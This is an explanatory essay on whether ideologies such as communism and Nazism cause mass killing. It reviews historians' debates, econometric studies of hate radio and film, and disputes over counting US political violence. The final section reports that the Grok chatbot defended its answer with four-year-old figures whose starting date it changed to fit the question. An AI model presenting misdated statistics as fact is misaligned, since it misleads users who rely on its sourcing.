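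But Valentino's theory still leaves room for ideology. He traces the killings under Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot to the attempt to transform society rapidly, which took property from huge numbers of people and caused economic collapse and famine. The desire for that transformation came from communist doctrine. In a 2004 review of his book, Alexander objected that Valentino does not explain where rulers get their beliefs about threats. If strategy can't explain why the Nazis thought they had to kill Jewish grandmothers in Poland, ideology is again the explanation.

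The war is a similarly limited explanation. Many countries went through the First World War, and several had civil wars afterwards, but only the Soviet government later forced its whole peasantry into collective farms.

### Communist states that didn't kill, and others that did

Communist ideology does not seem to be enough on its own to cause mass killing. Valentino finds that most communist states did not reach his threshold for mass killing, though several seem to have killed smaller numbers. Thirty years after the mass executions of 1937 and 1938, the Soviet Union's official doctrine was still Marxism-Leninism. The government was still imprisoning dissidents, but it no longer shot people on anything like that scale.

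The historian Martin Malia, who wrote the foreword to the English edition of the *Black Book*, attributes such differences to the loss of revolutionary zeal. That may be true, but the argument is circular if the only sign of zeal is the killing. A better test uses something historians can observe separately, such as whether the government was trying to abolish private farming. Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot all did this very quickly, and millions died. Poland's communists gave up the attempt in 1956, and Poland had no such famine. But Hungary and Bulgaria collectivised their farms without starving millions, so collectivisation doesn't always lead to mass famine.

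The Indian state of Kerala helps separate the effects of Marxist belief from those of political institutions. Communists won an election there in 1957 and have lost and regained office many times since. They governed under a constitution that protected courts, newspapers and rival parties, and they never carried out a mass killing. This suggests that much of the danger of communist government came from one-party rule. Lenin's ideas could still be a cause of mass killings elsewhere, since one-party rule was one of them, but it is harder to blame common ownership alone.

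Many non-communist governments have committed mass killings. Valentino's cases include the Ottoman Empire, Nazi Germany and Rwanda, as well as Guatemala, whose military government was fighting left-wing guerrillas. In Indonesia, the army and its allies killed perhaps half a million people in 1965 and 1966 because they were communists or suspected of it. Mass killing therefore doesn't require communism, but communism could still be a cause, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though non-smokers also get it. Whether communist rule makes mass killing more likely is a statistical question.

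Some historians doubt that "communism" is a useful category. Dallin (2000), reviewing *The Black Book of Communism*, saw no adequate explanation for grouping countries as different as Afghanistan and Hungary. Michael David-Fox similarly objected that Malia could group Soviet industrialisers with the Khmer Rouge, who emptied Cambodia's cities, only by reducing communism to parties founded by intellectuals. Nicolas Werth, who wrote the *Black Book*'s section on the Soviet Union, said that blaming communism for every communist state's crimes was like blaming a liberal for the crimes of every country that claimed to be liberal.

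Malia had defended the category in *Judging Nazism and Communism*, published in The National Interest. He acknowledged large differences between communist states but argued that they all had a Leninist party that set out to replace private property and the market with a command economy. Some of their leaders also had personal links, since Ho Chi Minh and Pol Pot had both belonged to the French Communist Party.

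Malia's definition is good enough for asking what one-party rule and the abolition of property tend to do, but it is much less useful for adding up deaths. Courtois's total includes 1.5 million for Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were fighting guerrillas. Valentino puts the mass killing there in the same category as Guatemala's, where an anti-communist army killed civilians in much the same way and for much the same reasons. The Afghan deaths are therefore weak evidence about communist doctrine.

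### Intentionalists and functionalists

Historians of the Holocaust have had a similar dispute about Nazi ideology. Intentionalists, such as Lucy Dawidowicz, held that Hitler had long intended to murder the Jews and did so when war gave him the chance. In 1919 he wrote that the final aim must be the complete removal of the Jews, and in January 1939 he publicly threatened the annihilation of Europe's Jews if another world war came.

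Functionalists, such as Hans Mommsen and Martin Broszat, thought the Holocaust grew out of how the Nazi regime worked. Nobody has found a written order from Hitler to exterminate all the Jews. Until 1941 the government mainly tried to drive Jews out, and in 1940 officials drew up plans to ship them to Madagascar. When the war made such plans impossible, officials in occupied Poland were left with ghettos they had overcrowded and starved. Rival agencies then proposed increasingly extreme solutions, a process Mommsen called cumulative radicalisation.

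Many historians now combine the intentionalist and functionalist accounts of the Holocaust. Ian Kershaw described officials "working towards the Führer", guessing what Hitler wanted and acting without waiting for orders. Even the functionalist account leaves a large role for ideology. Overcrowding can't explain why officials murdered the people in the ghettos instead of feeding them or letting them out. They considered murder because the regime had already decided that Jews had no place in Europe.

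The Nazi killings were more closely tied to doctrine than the communist ones because Nazi doctrine identified the victims by descent and treated their presence as the problem. A Jew could not escape by changing jobs, opinions or religion. The murders carried out the doctrine's aim, while the Soviet famine was a failure by Marxist standards. The philosopher Raymond Aron argued that the Nazis exterminated people as an end in itself and the communists as a means to something else. According to the Wilson Center's *Understanding Radical Evil*, the historian François Furet found absolute evil in Nazism's original intentions as well as in its practice.

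The contrast isn't perfect. Soviet officials deported the children of kulaks along with their parents, which is hard to distinguish from punishing people for their birth. But in 1938 the government began letting many of those children leave exile once they turned sixteen, and the Nazis made no such provision for Jews.

Communism also produced reformers. ZNetwork quotes Karel Bartošek, who co-wrote the *Black Book*, as saying that "Nazism never had a Khrushchev", but replies that Khrushchev crushed Hungary's government within months of denouncing Stalin. Bartošek still has a point, because a communist could use Marx to argue against the labour camps far more easily than a Nazi could use Hitler to argue against Auschwitz.

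A closer tie between doctrine and killing does not make the deaths worse for the victims. Malia cites the writers Vasily Grossman, Aleksander Wat and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who had experienced both systems and judged them comparably criminal. He suggests that they found murder in the name of humanity in a sense even more perverse.

### Radical ideas about security

Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, takes a middle position. He defines an ideology broadly, as a distinctive political worldview, and argues that every mass killing depends on one. But he thinks historians have paid too much attention to utopias and extraordinary hatreds, and that the ideas that matter most are extreme versions of ordinary ones about security, crime and war. Hardliners portray civilians as dangerous, guilty and foreign to the community. They praise violence against them as tough and dutiful,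 promise great benefits from it, and insist that there is no alternative.

One of his examples is the Ottoman Empire's destruction of its Armenian population from 1915 to 1917. Wartime strategy can't fully explain the genocide. Ottoman leaders feared that Armenian nationalists would side with Russia in the First World War, but the great majority of Armenians did not help Russia, the government had milder ways to prevent a revolt, and other empires with similar fears about minorities did not annihilate those groups. Genocide seemed sensible only to people who already believed certain things about Armenians.

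Sceptics point out that few killers are devoted believers. Leader Maynard accepts this but replies that an ideology can also shape the actions of people who don't believe in it. An official who doubts that the local engineers are saboteurs may still arrest them, because refusing would look like disloyalty. The official obeys because of social pressure, and ideology explains why that pressure is to arrest engineers.

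In Leader Maynard's theory, ideology is necessary for mass killing but never sufficient, because mass killing also requires a crisis and a hardline group strong enough to control the response. He tests the theory on Stalin's repression, the Guatemalan civil war, the Rwandan genocide and the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities. The bombing is an important case because it implies that democracies can act on such ideas too.

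One problem is that the definition is so broad. Anyone who organises a mass killing must have some belief about why the victims should die, so the claim that ideology is always involved risks being true by definition. The claim becomes a real prediction if researchers can identify the hardliners before the crisis and show that moderates in the same position would have acted differently. The theory also concerns campaigns that deliberately target civilians, so it explains less about the famines that account for most deaths under communism.

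If Leader Maynard is right, "communism" and "capitalism" are often the wrong units for a death toll. Stalin and Nikolai Bukharin were both Bolsheviks, but in 1928 Bukharin opposed Stalin's policy of taking the peasants' grain by force. Stalin's view of the peasants as a threat explains that disagreement better than communist doctrine alone, since both men held the doctrine.

### "That was not real communism"

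Defenders of an ideology often reply that the regime was not a real example of it. This can be a fair distinction. Marx expected communism to end in a society without classes or a state, and no government has ever claimed to have reached it. Soviet leaders called their own system socialism. So nobody has lived under communism in Marx's sense, but this doesn't answer people who ask what happens when a party tries to achieve it.

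The defence is stronger if someone drew the distinction before the outcome was known. In 1918 the Marxist revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg criticised Lenin for suppressing elections and the press, and wrote that freedom only for the government's supporters was no freedom at all. Stalin's famine began more than a decade later, so she was not making excuses for it. The defence is much weaker when people praise a regime as socialist while it seems to be succeeding and disown it once it fails, as the economist Kristian Niemietz argues Western admirers did with one socialist state after another.

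"That was not real capitalism" works the same way. Defenders of free markets say it about the East India Company, which had a legal monopoly and an army. They are right if capitalism means voluntary exchange in competitive markets, and Adam Smith attacked the company's monopoly as early as 1776. But if it means private ownership for profit, the company was capitalist, since private investors owned and traded its shares. Both definitions are reasonable, but a writer has to choose one and use it consistently.

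The defence that a country did not really follow an ideology can't be tested if good results are part of the ideology's definition. If a state that kills people no longer counts as socialist, no evidence could show that socialism kills. The philosopher Stephen Hicks writes that "every liberal capitalist country has a solid record for being humane". That claim is testable only if he would still count Britain as liberal and capitalist after the Bengal famine. A model can assess any "not real" claim by identifying which features a country must have to qualify, and whether someone could check for them without knowing how many people died there.

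### Rousseau, Darwin and Marx

People also blame thinkers who died long before the killing. Jean-Jacques Rousseau died in 1778, fifteen years before the Terror, in which French revolutionary courts sentenced some 17,000 people to death. The historian Jacob Talmon saw him as a founder of "totalitarian democracy". Rousseau wrote that anyone who refused to obey the general will, the common interest of the whole people, would be "forced to be free", and Robespierre admired him deeply.

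But Rousseau had also written that one of tyranny's most detestable maxims is that a government may sacrifice an innocent person to save the many. He denied that representatives could exercise the people's sovereignty for them, which the revolutionary assembly claimed to do. Opponents of the Revolution quoted him too, and the politicians who overthrew Robespierre in July 1794 gave Rousseau a hero's burial in the Panthéon that October. If people on every side used the same author, his books can't explain why one side chose terror, and at most they gave Robespierre a justification for it.

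The link between Charles Darwin and Nazism is more contested. The historian Richard Weikart argues in *From Darwin to Hitler* that Darwinism weakened the belief that every human life is sacred and gave the Nazis a scientific case for treating racial struggle as good. He doesn't claim that Darwinism made the Holocaust inevitable. Robert Richards, a historian of science, replies in *Was Hitler a Darwinian?* that Hitler's racial ideas came from other sources. Arthur de Gobineau had ranked the human races several years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and Houston Stewart Chamberlain, whom Hitler admired, rejected Darwin's theory. Weikart answers that Nazi schools taught evolution and that leading Nazi racial scientists accepted it.

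Richards and Weikart can both be partly right, because Richards mainly discusses where Hitler's ideas came from, while Weikart also discusses what made them respectable. Evolutionary language probably helped to persuade doctors and officials. But it didn't make Jews the target, since European antisemitism was many centuries older than Darwin. A causal link also wouldn't be evidence against evolution, which is a theory about nature and is true regardless of how the Nazis used it.

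Marx's connection to Stalin is much closer than Rousseau's to Robespierre or Darwin's to Hitler. Stalin studied Marx, ruled in his name, and abolished private property, as Marx had demanded. *The Black Book of Communism*, a Future of Freedom Foundation review of the book of the same name, quotes Marx's 1875 statement that the state between capitalism and communism could only be "the revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat". Critics also cite an 1849 article by Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels about peoples whom the revolution would sweep away. The historian Andrzej Walicki describes it as an outright call for genocide, though others think Engels may have meant that larger nations would absorb these peoples.

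Marx's term "dictatorship" is less clear than it sounds. Engels later gave as an example the Paris Commune of 1871, which had an elected council with several political factions. Karl Kautsky, the most prominent Marxist after Engels's death, condemned the Bolshevik dictatorship in 1918. The one-party state, the secret police and the hostage-taking came from Lenin. Alexander Yakovlev, who led Russia's commission on the victims of political repression, said Stalin's punitive methods had all existed under Lenin.

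So Marx bears some responsibility for the goal but much less for the methods. He also gave his followers few reasons for restraint, because he dismissed individual rights as a product of capitalist society. A Marxist who wanted to resist Stalin could find arguments for elections in Marx, but very little support for the idea that a kulak had rights the revolution must respect.

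## Measured effects of propaganda and belief on violence

Arguments about how far Marx led to Stalin rest on texts, biographies and comparisons between a few countries. Economists have tried to measure the effect of hateful messages more directly, by looking for places where some people heard a message and others didn't, for reasons unrelated to how violent those people already were.

### A hill between a village and a radio station

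In April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government within days, and by late July soldiers, militias and civilians had killed between 500,000 and a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a radio station Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them.

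*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much of the violence the station caused, using records from the local courts that tried suspects afterwards. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly in militias, and 433,000 for violence as individuals. The study covers 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

Simply comparing villages with and without reception would be misleading. RTLM's founders probably chose transmitter sites that reached as many Hutus as possible, so the places with good reception differed in other ways too. Yanagizawa-Drott's solution is a version of what economists call an instrumental-variable argument. In full, such an argument has five steps:

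1. Find something that changed people's exposure by accident. Rwanda is so hilly that a ridge can block the signal to one village and not to the next.
2. Remove the other reasons for good or bad reception. Yanagizawa-Drott adjusted for each village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and how uneven its land was, and compared villages only within the same commune, a district of roughly ten villages. The remaining differences come mainly from hills that happen to stand in the way.
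3. Check that these differences look accidental. Within communes, coverage had no significant link with population or with distance from roads, towns and the border.
4. Compare the violence in villages with more and less coverage.
5. Divide the result by the effect of coverage on listening:

> effect of listening = difference in violence ÷ difference in the share of people listening

Suppose villages with reception had 60 more prosecutions each, and reception raised the share of people listening from 20 to 50 percent. Having everyone in a village listen, rather than no one, would then add 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 prosecutions. Nobody recorded who listened to RTLM, so Yanagizawa-Drott stops at the fourth step and reports the effect of reception.

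The argument holds only if the hills changed how many people heard the station and their position was unrelated to other causes of violence. The fifth step also requires that better reception made nobody listen less, which is easy to accept. It is harder to be sure that the hills affected violence only through RTLM, because a ridge that blocks a signal might also slow down a lorry carrying militiamen.

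Yanagizawa-Drott used the state station, Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much milder, to test whether radio in general affected violence. Radio Rwanda's signal coverage had no significant effect, as one would expect if RTLM's effect came from its content. But the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect nearly as large as RTLM's.

### How much violence the station caused

In the most detailed version of the model, a village with full RTLM coverage had about 62 percent more prosecutions than a village with none. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 157 percent, so the true effect could be tiny or more than double the violence.

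Coverage in one village also increased militia violence in villages up to 10 kilometres away, probably because militiamen who had heard the broadcasts travelled and recruited others. Counting this spillover, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 29 percent of prosecutions for militia violence to the station, but only 6.5 percent of prosecutions for individual violence. Together these come to about 51,000 people, or 9.9 percent of everyone prosecuted. The estimate's standard deviation is about 21,000, which gives a rough range of 9,000 to 93,000.

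These are numbers of perpetrators. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, the station caused about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative.

The main objection is that radio reception is a poor measure of listening. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that people in rural Africa carried radios into the fields and gathered where the signal was good. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told his neighbours what he had heard. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also tested whether the radio data helped predict which villages had more violence. Given two villages chosen at random, the model ranked them correctly 64.4 percent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 percent without it.

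This shows that radio was not the main reason some villages were more violent than others, but it is weaker evidence that radio had no effect. The amount of violence varied enormously between villages, so a cause that added 12 percent in some of them would barely improve a prediction. If people without reception at home heard the broadcasts elsewhere, the study may underestimate the station's influence, because people in its comparison villages were exposed too.

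Danning also cites the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. But Yanagizawa-Drott deliberately avoided this comparison because it could easily hide an effect. Coverage was better in the north, where there were fewer Tutsis and where the advancing Tutsi rebels stopped the killing sooner.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus questions the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. He notes that violence began early in many places that RTLM probably didn't reach. The judgment against the station's founders lists only about ten cases in which RTLM named people or places that killers then attacked. Most of the 210 perpetrators Straus interviewed said that local people had recruited them face to face. He still concludes that radio had a "marginal but real impact",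 which is compatible with an estimate of 10 percent. A later version of his study, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), again finds some marginal effects, particularly around the capital.

A disagreement about the power of one transmitter could matter more. To map radio coverage, Yanagizawa-Drott assumed a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the west, based on data from the government broadcasting office. According to Straus, a Rwandan technician testified that this transmitter was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital. If the technician was right, the signal didn't reach as far as the map shows.

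### Radio in Germany before and after Hitler took power

In Germany the same radio network carried opposite messages within a few years. Until 1929 it broadcast almost no politics. The government then introduced political programmes that favoured the democratic parties and kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis controlled the radio, and he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

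Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared election results in 958 districts with differences in radio signal strength and subscriptions. They estimate that radio lowered the Nazi vote share in September 1930 from 22.3 percent to 18.2 percent, and that radio in early 1933 raised it that March from 41.0 percent to 43.9 percent. They call these effects modest but important.

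The effect of radio changed direction when its content did, which is hard to explain by the fact that districts with good reception were richer and more urban than others. A better objection is that in early 1933 the Nazis also gained control of the police, arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. If they intimidated voters more in places with good reception, the estimated effect of radio includes some of the effect of violence.

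Besides votes, Adena and colleagues examined antisemitic acts in up to 1,391 cities. Nazi broadcasts increased the number of antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and the number of Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942. Those deportations mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. The broadcasts had the strongest effect in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been low, they reduced both deportations and letters.

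That reversal implies that at least some listeners responded to the message itself, and that some of them rejected it. If the broadcasts had only signaled to people who already hated Jews that nobody would punish them, they wouldn't have made anyone less hostile. Danning cites a similar finding from the United States, where broadband internet increased racial hate crimes only in areas that already had more racism.

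### Prejudice that lasted six centuries

Adena and colleagues measured historical antisemitism partly by the massacres of Jews in some German towns during the Black Death of 1348–50, when many Germans blamed Jews for the plague. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth found that these massacres reliably predict which places had more antisemitic violence in the 1920s, more Nazi votes, more deportations after 1933 and more attacks on synagogues. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

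This is evidence that a belief can last for centuries in one place, but it shows causation less clearly than the data from the Rwandan hills. The plague massacres weren't randomly distributed across towns, so something else about a town, such as weak protection for minorities, could have led to violence in both periods. Voigtländer and Voth report that political extremism and general attitudes to violence don't explain their results, which rules out two alternatives but not all. Neighbouring towns also tend to be alike, so a large sample can contain less independent evidence than its size suggests.

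If they are right, Nazi doctrine had more effect where an older hatred had survived, and the two together caused many deaths.

### *The Birth of a Nation*

The 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* portrays the founding of the Ku Klux Klan and is full of racist stereotypes. Distributors took it from city to city for about five years. The economist Desmond Ang used newspaper advertisements to work out when it reached each place, as he explains in *Tracing the Impact of Early Popular Media on Racial Hate* (EconoFact, 2023). Ang's paper *The Birth of a Nation* finds that lynchings and race riots rose sharply when the film arrived in a county.

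The film probably didn't reach places at random, so Ang estimates its effect on the Klan using another instrument, the location of theatres that existed before its release. A county with a theatre was more likely to get the film, and Ang finds that the film significantly increased local support for the Klan in the 1920s. The estimate is valid only if theatres had no other connection with the Klan's growth. That is doubtful, because places with theatres probably had more people and more money, and Klan recruiters might have gone there anyway.

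The evidence on timing is more convincing. As Danning observes, people can travel to find a radio signal, so dates often measure exposure better than places do. But a rise in violence around a screening may include attacks that would have happened a few months later without the film.

Ang also reports more hate crimes and hate groups a century later in the counties where the film had screened. This finding is the least secure of the three because a hundred years of migration and politics separate the screenings from the outcome. *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (Kaestner 2023) re-examines the validity of all three.

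### Comparing whole countries

Political scientists have also looked for ideology's effect by comparing governments. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Harff examined 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the authorities or their rivals went on to commit genocide or politicide, the mass killing of political opponents. Harff compared these 35 cases with the other 91 to find what distinguished them.

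One risk factor was an exclusionary ideology, meaning that the ruling elite's official beliefs justified persecuting certain groups. According to Yanagizawa-Drott's summary, a conflict was significantly more likely to turn into mass killing when the government held such an ideology.

This evidence is closer to what people want to know about ideologies, but it is much less secure. Leaders may adopt an exclusionary ideology because they already feel threatened or already intend to kill, so its adoption is not random in the way an accident of geography is. Researchers who classify a government's beliefs also usually know what it did next, which may bias them. It is hard to read a Khmer Rouge speech without thinking of the killing fields. The sample of 35 cases is also very small for separating the effects of ideology, dictatorship and war.

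Later tests of the model have focused on prediction. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett 2011) used more than ten years of new data and found that Harff's model did not produce a usable forecast without adjustments. Hazlett's adjusted version cast doubt on two of its warning signs, previous genocides and the ethnic character of the ruling elite, but not on exclusionary ideology. Woocher (2007), of the United States Institute of Peace, had already described significant limitations in a leading model of genocide risk. A poor forecast doesn't prove that a factor has no effect, for the same reason that Danning's test doesn't prove that RTLM had none.

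Research on leaders has produced similar findings. The political scientist Nam Kyu Kim found that, from 1955 to 2004, leaders who came to power through revolution were more likely than others to begin a genocide or politicide. This was true later in their rule as well as in the unstable years just after the revolution, so instability can't be the whole explanation. But revolutionaries differ from other leaders in more than their beliefs. They have usually won power by force and often command a loyal army.

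An exclusionary ideology is one that justifies persecution, whatever its position on property. The category can therefore include the ideologies of both communist governments and governments that killed communists, so none of these findings ranks communism against capitalism.

### From one radio station to a whole ideology

The Rwandan study is best suited to a question governments faced in 1994, which was whether to jam RTLM. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers, asked other countries to do it. The US Defense Department put the cost at about $4 million, and American officials decided against it. Yanagizawa-Drott's result suggests that jamming would have prevented substantial violence if the génocidaires had not found another way to spread the same message, a possibility his calculation doesn't account for.

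Hutu extremism's share of the violence could be close to 100 percent, even though the study attributes only 10 percent to RTLM. A comparison between villages can only detect the effects of what differed between them, and every village had the same government, the same official policy of extermination and the same school lessons that taught ethnic stereotypes. Where a local official persuaded people to kill without any help from the radio, the study correctly doesn't attribute those killings to RTLM, but they could still be due to the ideology. The study of Ukrainian famine deaths has the same limitation.

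The estimate also applies only to particular circumstances. An instrumental-variable study measures a local average treatment effect, the average effect on people whose exposure the instrument changed. In Rwanda those were villagers whose radio reception depended on whether hills blocked the signal, and they were living through a war under a government that was already organising massacres. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that such an estimate can't disprove Straus's argument that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. The same broadcasts in a peaceful country might have had no effect. Yanagizawa-Drott leaves open how far the results apply elsewhere.

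The German results are just as hard to extend. Radio may have added 2.9 points to the Nazi vote in March 1933, but Hitler was already chancellor by then, and the Nazis would have been the largest party even without those votes. To turn the 2.9 points into a number of deaths, someone would have to estimate how a slightly smaller victory would have changed the dictatorship, then the war, then the Holocaust.

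Communism and capitalism over a century have no comparison group like the villages where hills blocked radio propaganda. Both ideologies reached nearly every country, changed repeatedly, and influenced the governments that opposed them as well as those that adopted them. Researchers could still study narrower questions, such as whether Chinese counties with more committed party officials lost more people in the Great Leap Forward. Even a very good study of this would show only how counties under Mao differed, and would miss the effects of what his government did to all of them.

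## Selective counting of harms and benefits

People who want to rank communism against capitalism usually compare death tolls. Such a comparison can mislead even when every number is accurate. Selective accounting means applying different inclusion rules, baselines or standards of blame to different ideologies. People may do this sincerely, since most people look harder for excuses when someone accuses their own side.

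At least seven choices can produce it:

| Choice | How it can favour one side |
|---|---|
| Dates | Starting the Soviet count in 1922 leaves out most of the civil war |
| Places | Counting deaths in Britain but not in its colonies leaves out India's famines |
| Kinds of harm | Counting only executions leaves out most deaths under communism |
| Adherents | Classing the Khmer Rouge as nationalists removes some 2 million deaths from communism's total |
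| Standard of blame | Blaming one government for failing to send food, and another only for shooting people |
| Comparator | Comparing one regime with the government it replaced, and another with the best-run country of its time |
| Benefits | Subtracting the lives that vaccines and clinics saved, but only for one side |

### Political killings in the United States

The effect of these choices is easier to see where nobody disputes the number of dead. In February 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an analysis by Alex Nowrasteh of politically motivated attackers who killed at least one person on US soil from 1975 to 2025. Nowrasteh found 208 such attackers, who murdered 3,577 people, about 0.35 percent of all murder victims in that period.

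| Attackers' ideology | All attacks | Without 9/11 | Without 9/11 and Oklahoma City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 3,118 (87%) | 139 (23%) | 139 (32%) |
| Right-wing | 363 (10%) | 363 (61%) | 195 (45%) |
| Left-wing | 68 (2%) | 68 (11%) | 68 (16%) |
| Other or unknown | 28 (1%) | 28 (5%) | 28 (7%) |
| Total | 3,577 | 598 | 430 |

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,979 people, and Timothy McVeigh's 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168. If every attack counts, Islamists killed more than eight times as many people as right-wing attackers did, but without those two attacks, right-wing attackers killed the most.

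Nowrasteh prefers the last column. He decided which attacks to remove with a test for extreme values:

> z = 0.6745 × (ln(deaths) − median) ÷ MAD

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the median is the middle value of ln(deaths) across all attacks, and MAD is the median distance from that middle value. An attack is extreme if z is above 3.5 or below −3.5. Only Oklahoma City, at 4.31, and 9/11, at 7.31, passed the threshold.

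The test makes the choice less arbitrary, and removing extreme attacks is sensible for describing a typical attack or a trend. But someone who asks which ideology killed the most people is asking about all the victims. The same test, applied to the ten figures in Stéphane Courtois's list for communism, would remove China, the Soviet Union and the very small figure for the international movement. About 9 million of his 94 million deaths would remain, too few to be a credible death toll for communism.

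The September 2025 version of the analysis left out 9/11 but kept Oklahoma City. The Washington Examiner's *Liberals rely on skewed studies to claim right-wing violence is more common* (2025) pointed out that this raised the right's share of the murders from 11 to 63 percent. The complaint was fair, because any argument for leaving out 9/11 on account of its size also applies to Oklahoma City. The 2026 version gives all three counts and leaves both attacks out of its preferred count.

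The right killed more people than the left in all three columns. In the last column the gap is 127 deaths, so a single left-wing attack as deadly as the Oklahoma City bombing would reverse the order. Nowrasteh makes the same point and warns partisans not to use such small numbers against their opponents.

### Which killers count

Cato counts a murder only if a private attacker planned it to advance a political, religious or social goal. Nowrasteh judged motives mainly from what attackers wrote and said, not from whom they attacked. He left out Devin Kelley, who had criticised Christianity online and murdered 26 people in a Texas church in 2017, because Kelley was pursuing his estranged wife's family. He also left out Richard Poplawski, a white nationalist who killed three police officers after his mother asked them to remove him from her home.

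The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, uses a broader rule than Cato. According to the Washington Examiner, the League counts murders by white supremacists that arose from robberies and custody disputes, and it attributes 76 percent of extremist murders to the right and 4 percent to the left. Its count includes people whom extremists killed for any reason, while Cato counts only those killed for the extremists' cause. Writers often blur the same distinction when they count everyone who died under a communist government as killed by communism.

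To check the labels, four people, including Nowrasteh, classified the attackers' ideologies without consulting each other. They agreed 95.7 percent of the time. Since people would sometimes agree by luck, Nowrasteh also reports a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The result was about 0.94, which is good evidence that one person's judgement didn't determine the labels.

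Agreement doesn't show that the categories are right, though, because all four coders used the same ones. Cato's rules place incels, men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners, on the right because their beliefs are misogynistic and favour hierarchy. If the rules had placed incels on the left, the coders could have agreed just as often. The Washington Examiner objects to the placement, citing a 2022 University of Texas survey in which 44.7 percent of incels described themselves as left-leaning and 38.9 percent as right-leaning. The placement matters little here because there were only a few incel killers. Kappa also measures only agreement about ideology, not about which killings belong on the list.

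Other critics wanted Cato to include deaths in the riots that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Nowrasteh replied that most of the 19 best-known homicides were either ordinary crimes or shootings of looters. He added that counting every death that follows from a political decision would require a study of how public policy affects death rates, which he thinks is probably impossible. Most death totals for communism and capitalism are attempts to count all such deaths.

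### Counting attacks instead of deaths

Another American count seemed to support the opposite conclusion. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counted five left-wing attacks or plots from January to 4 July 2025 and only one from the right, the murder of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband. This was the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents had outnumbered right-wing ones.

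The same report put deaths over the previous decade at 13 from left-wing attacks, 112 from right-wing attacks and 82 from jihadist attacks. Partisans on either side could therefore quote it accurately to support their case by choosing different periods and measures. A White House spokesman used it to blame Democrats for a "30-year high" in left-wing terrorism.

Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) argued that five incidents were too few to support such a claim. It also questioned CSIS's choice of incidents. In one of the five, a woman approached police with two Molotov cocktails and told them she had meant to kill senior officials. CSIS left out a case in which police accused a 17-year-old from online neo-Nazi groups of killing his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Donald Trump. Four more cases like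 his would have erased the left's lead. A broader dataset, which one of the critics had helped produce, contained 154 terrorist plots and attacks of all kinds in the same six months.

Critics on the right objected that CSIS leaves out most attacks on property, such as those during the 2020 protests and against Tesla cars in early 2025. An earlier article, *The Devil's in the Details*, accused CSIS and another think tank of coding their data in ways that obscured left-wing and Black separatist violence.

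Byman and McCabe, who wrote the report, largely accepted that counting and classifying attacks is subjective. In *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism* (2025), they listed 11 recurring problems. Some concern which attacks to include, such as those by people with severe mental illness, and others concern how to label them. The gunmen who attacked El Paso in 2019 and Buffalo in 2022, for example, combined white supremacy with fears about the environment, and CSIS classed both attacks as right-wing. CSIS usually classes violence over Israel and Palestine as ethnonationalist, although some recent attackers could equally count as left-wing.

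The paper also warns that the number of plots recorded depends partly on where police look. After 2001, officers searched hardest for jihadists, so they found more jihadist plots, including some that might never have become attacks. For much of American history, nobody recorded white supremacist violence as terrorism.

These problems weaken one of the two CSIS findings much more than the other. Reclassifying a few cases could reverse a lead of five incidents to one, but not a difference of 112 deaths to 13. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat*, based on 556 cases of far-left radicalisation, found support for neither a simple surge nor a simple decline.

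### Grok's answer and Musk's objection

In June 2025 a user of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) reports that Grok called right-wing violence "more frequent and deadly", citing the Capitol riot of January 2021 and the El Paso shooting. Grok described left-wing violence as rising but less lethal and often aimed at property. The Independent's *Elon Musk calls Grok answer a 'major fail'* also quotes Grok's caveat that attribution was contentious "due to varying definitions of violence".

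Musk replied that the answer was "objectively false" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media". When another user asked whether it agreed, Grok defended the answer with figures it attributed to CSIS and a study in the journal PNAS. It cited 267 incidents and 91 deaths for the right since 2016, compared with 66 incidents and 19 deaths for the left.

All four numbers match those in a Washington Post analysis of CSIS data from four years earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of that analysis, *The rise of domestic terrorism is fueled mostly by far-right extremists* (2021), gives them as totals since 2015. Grok had therefore used old figures and changed their starting date to fit the question.

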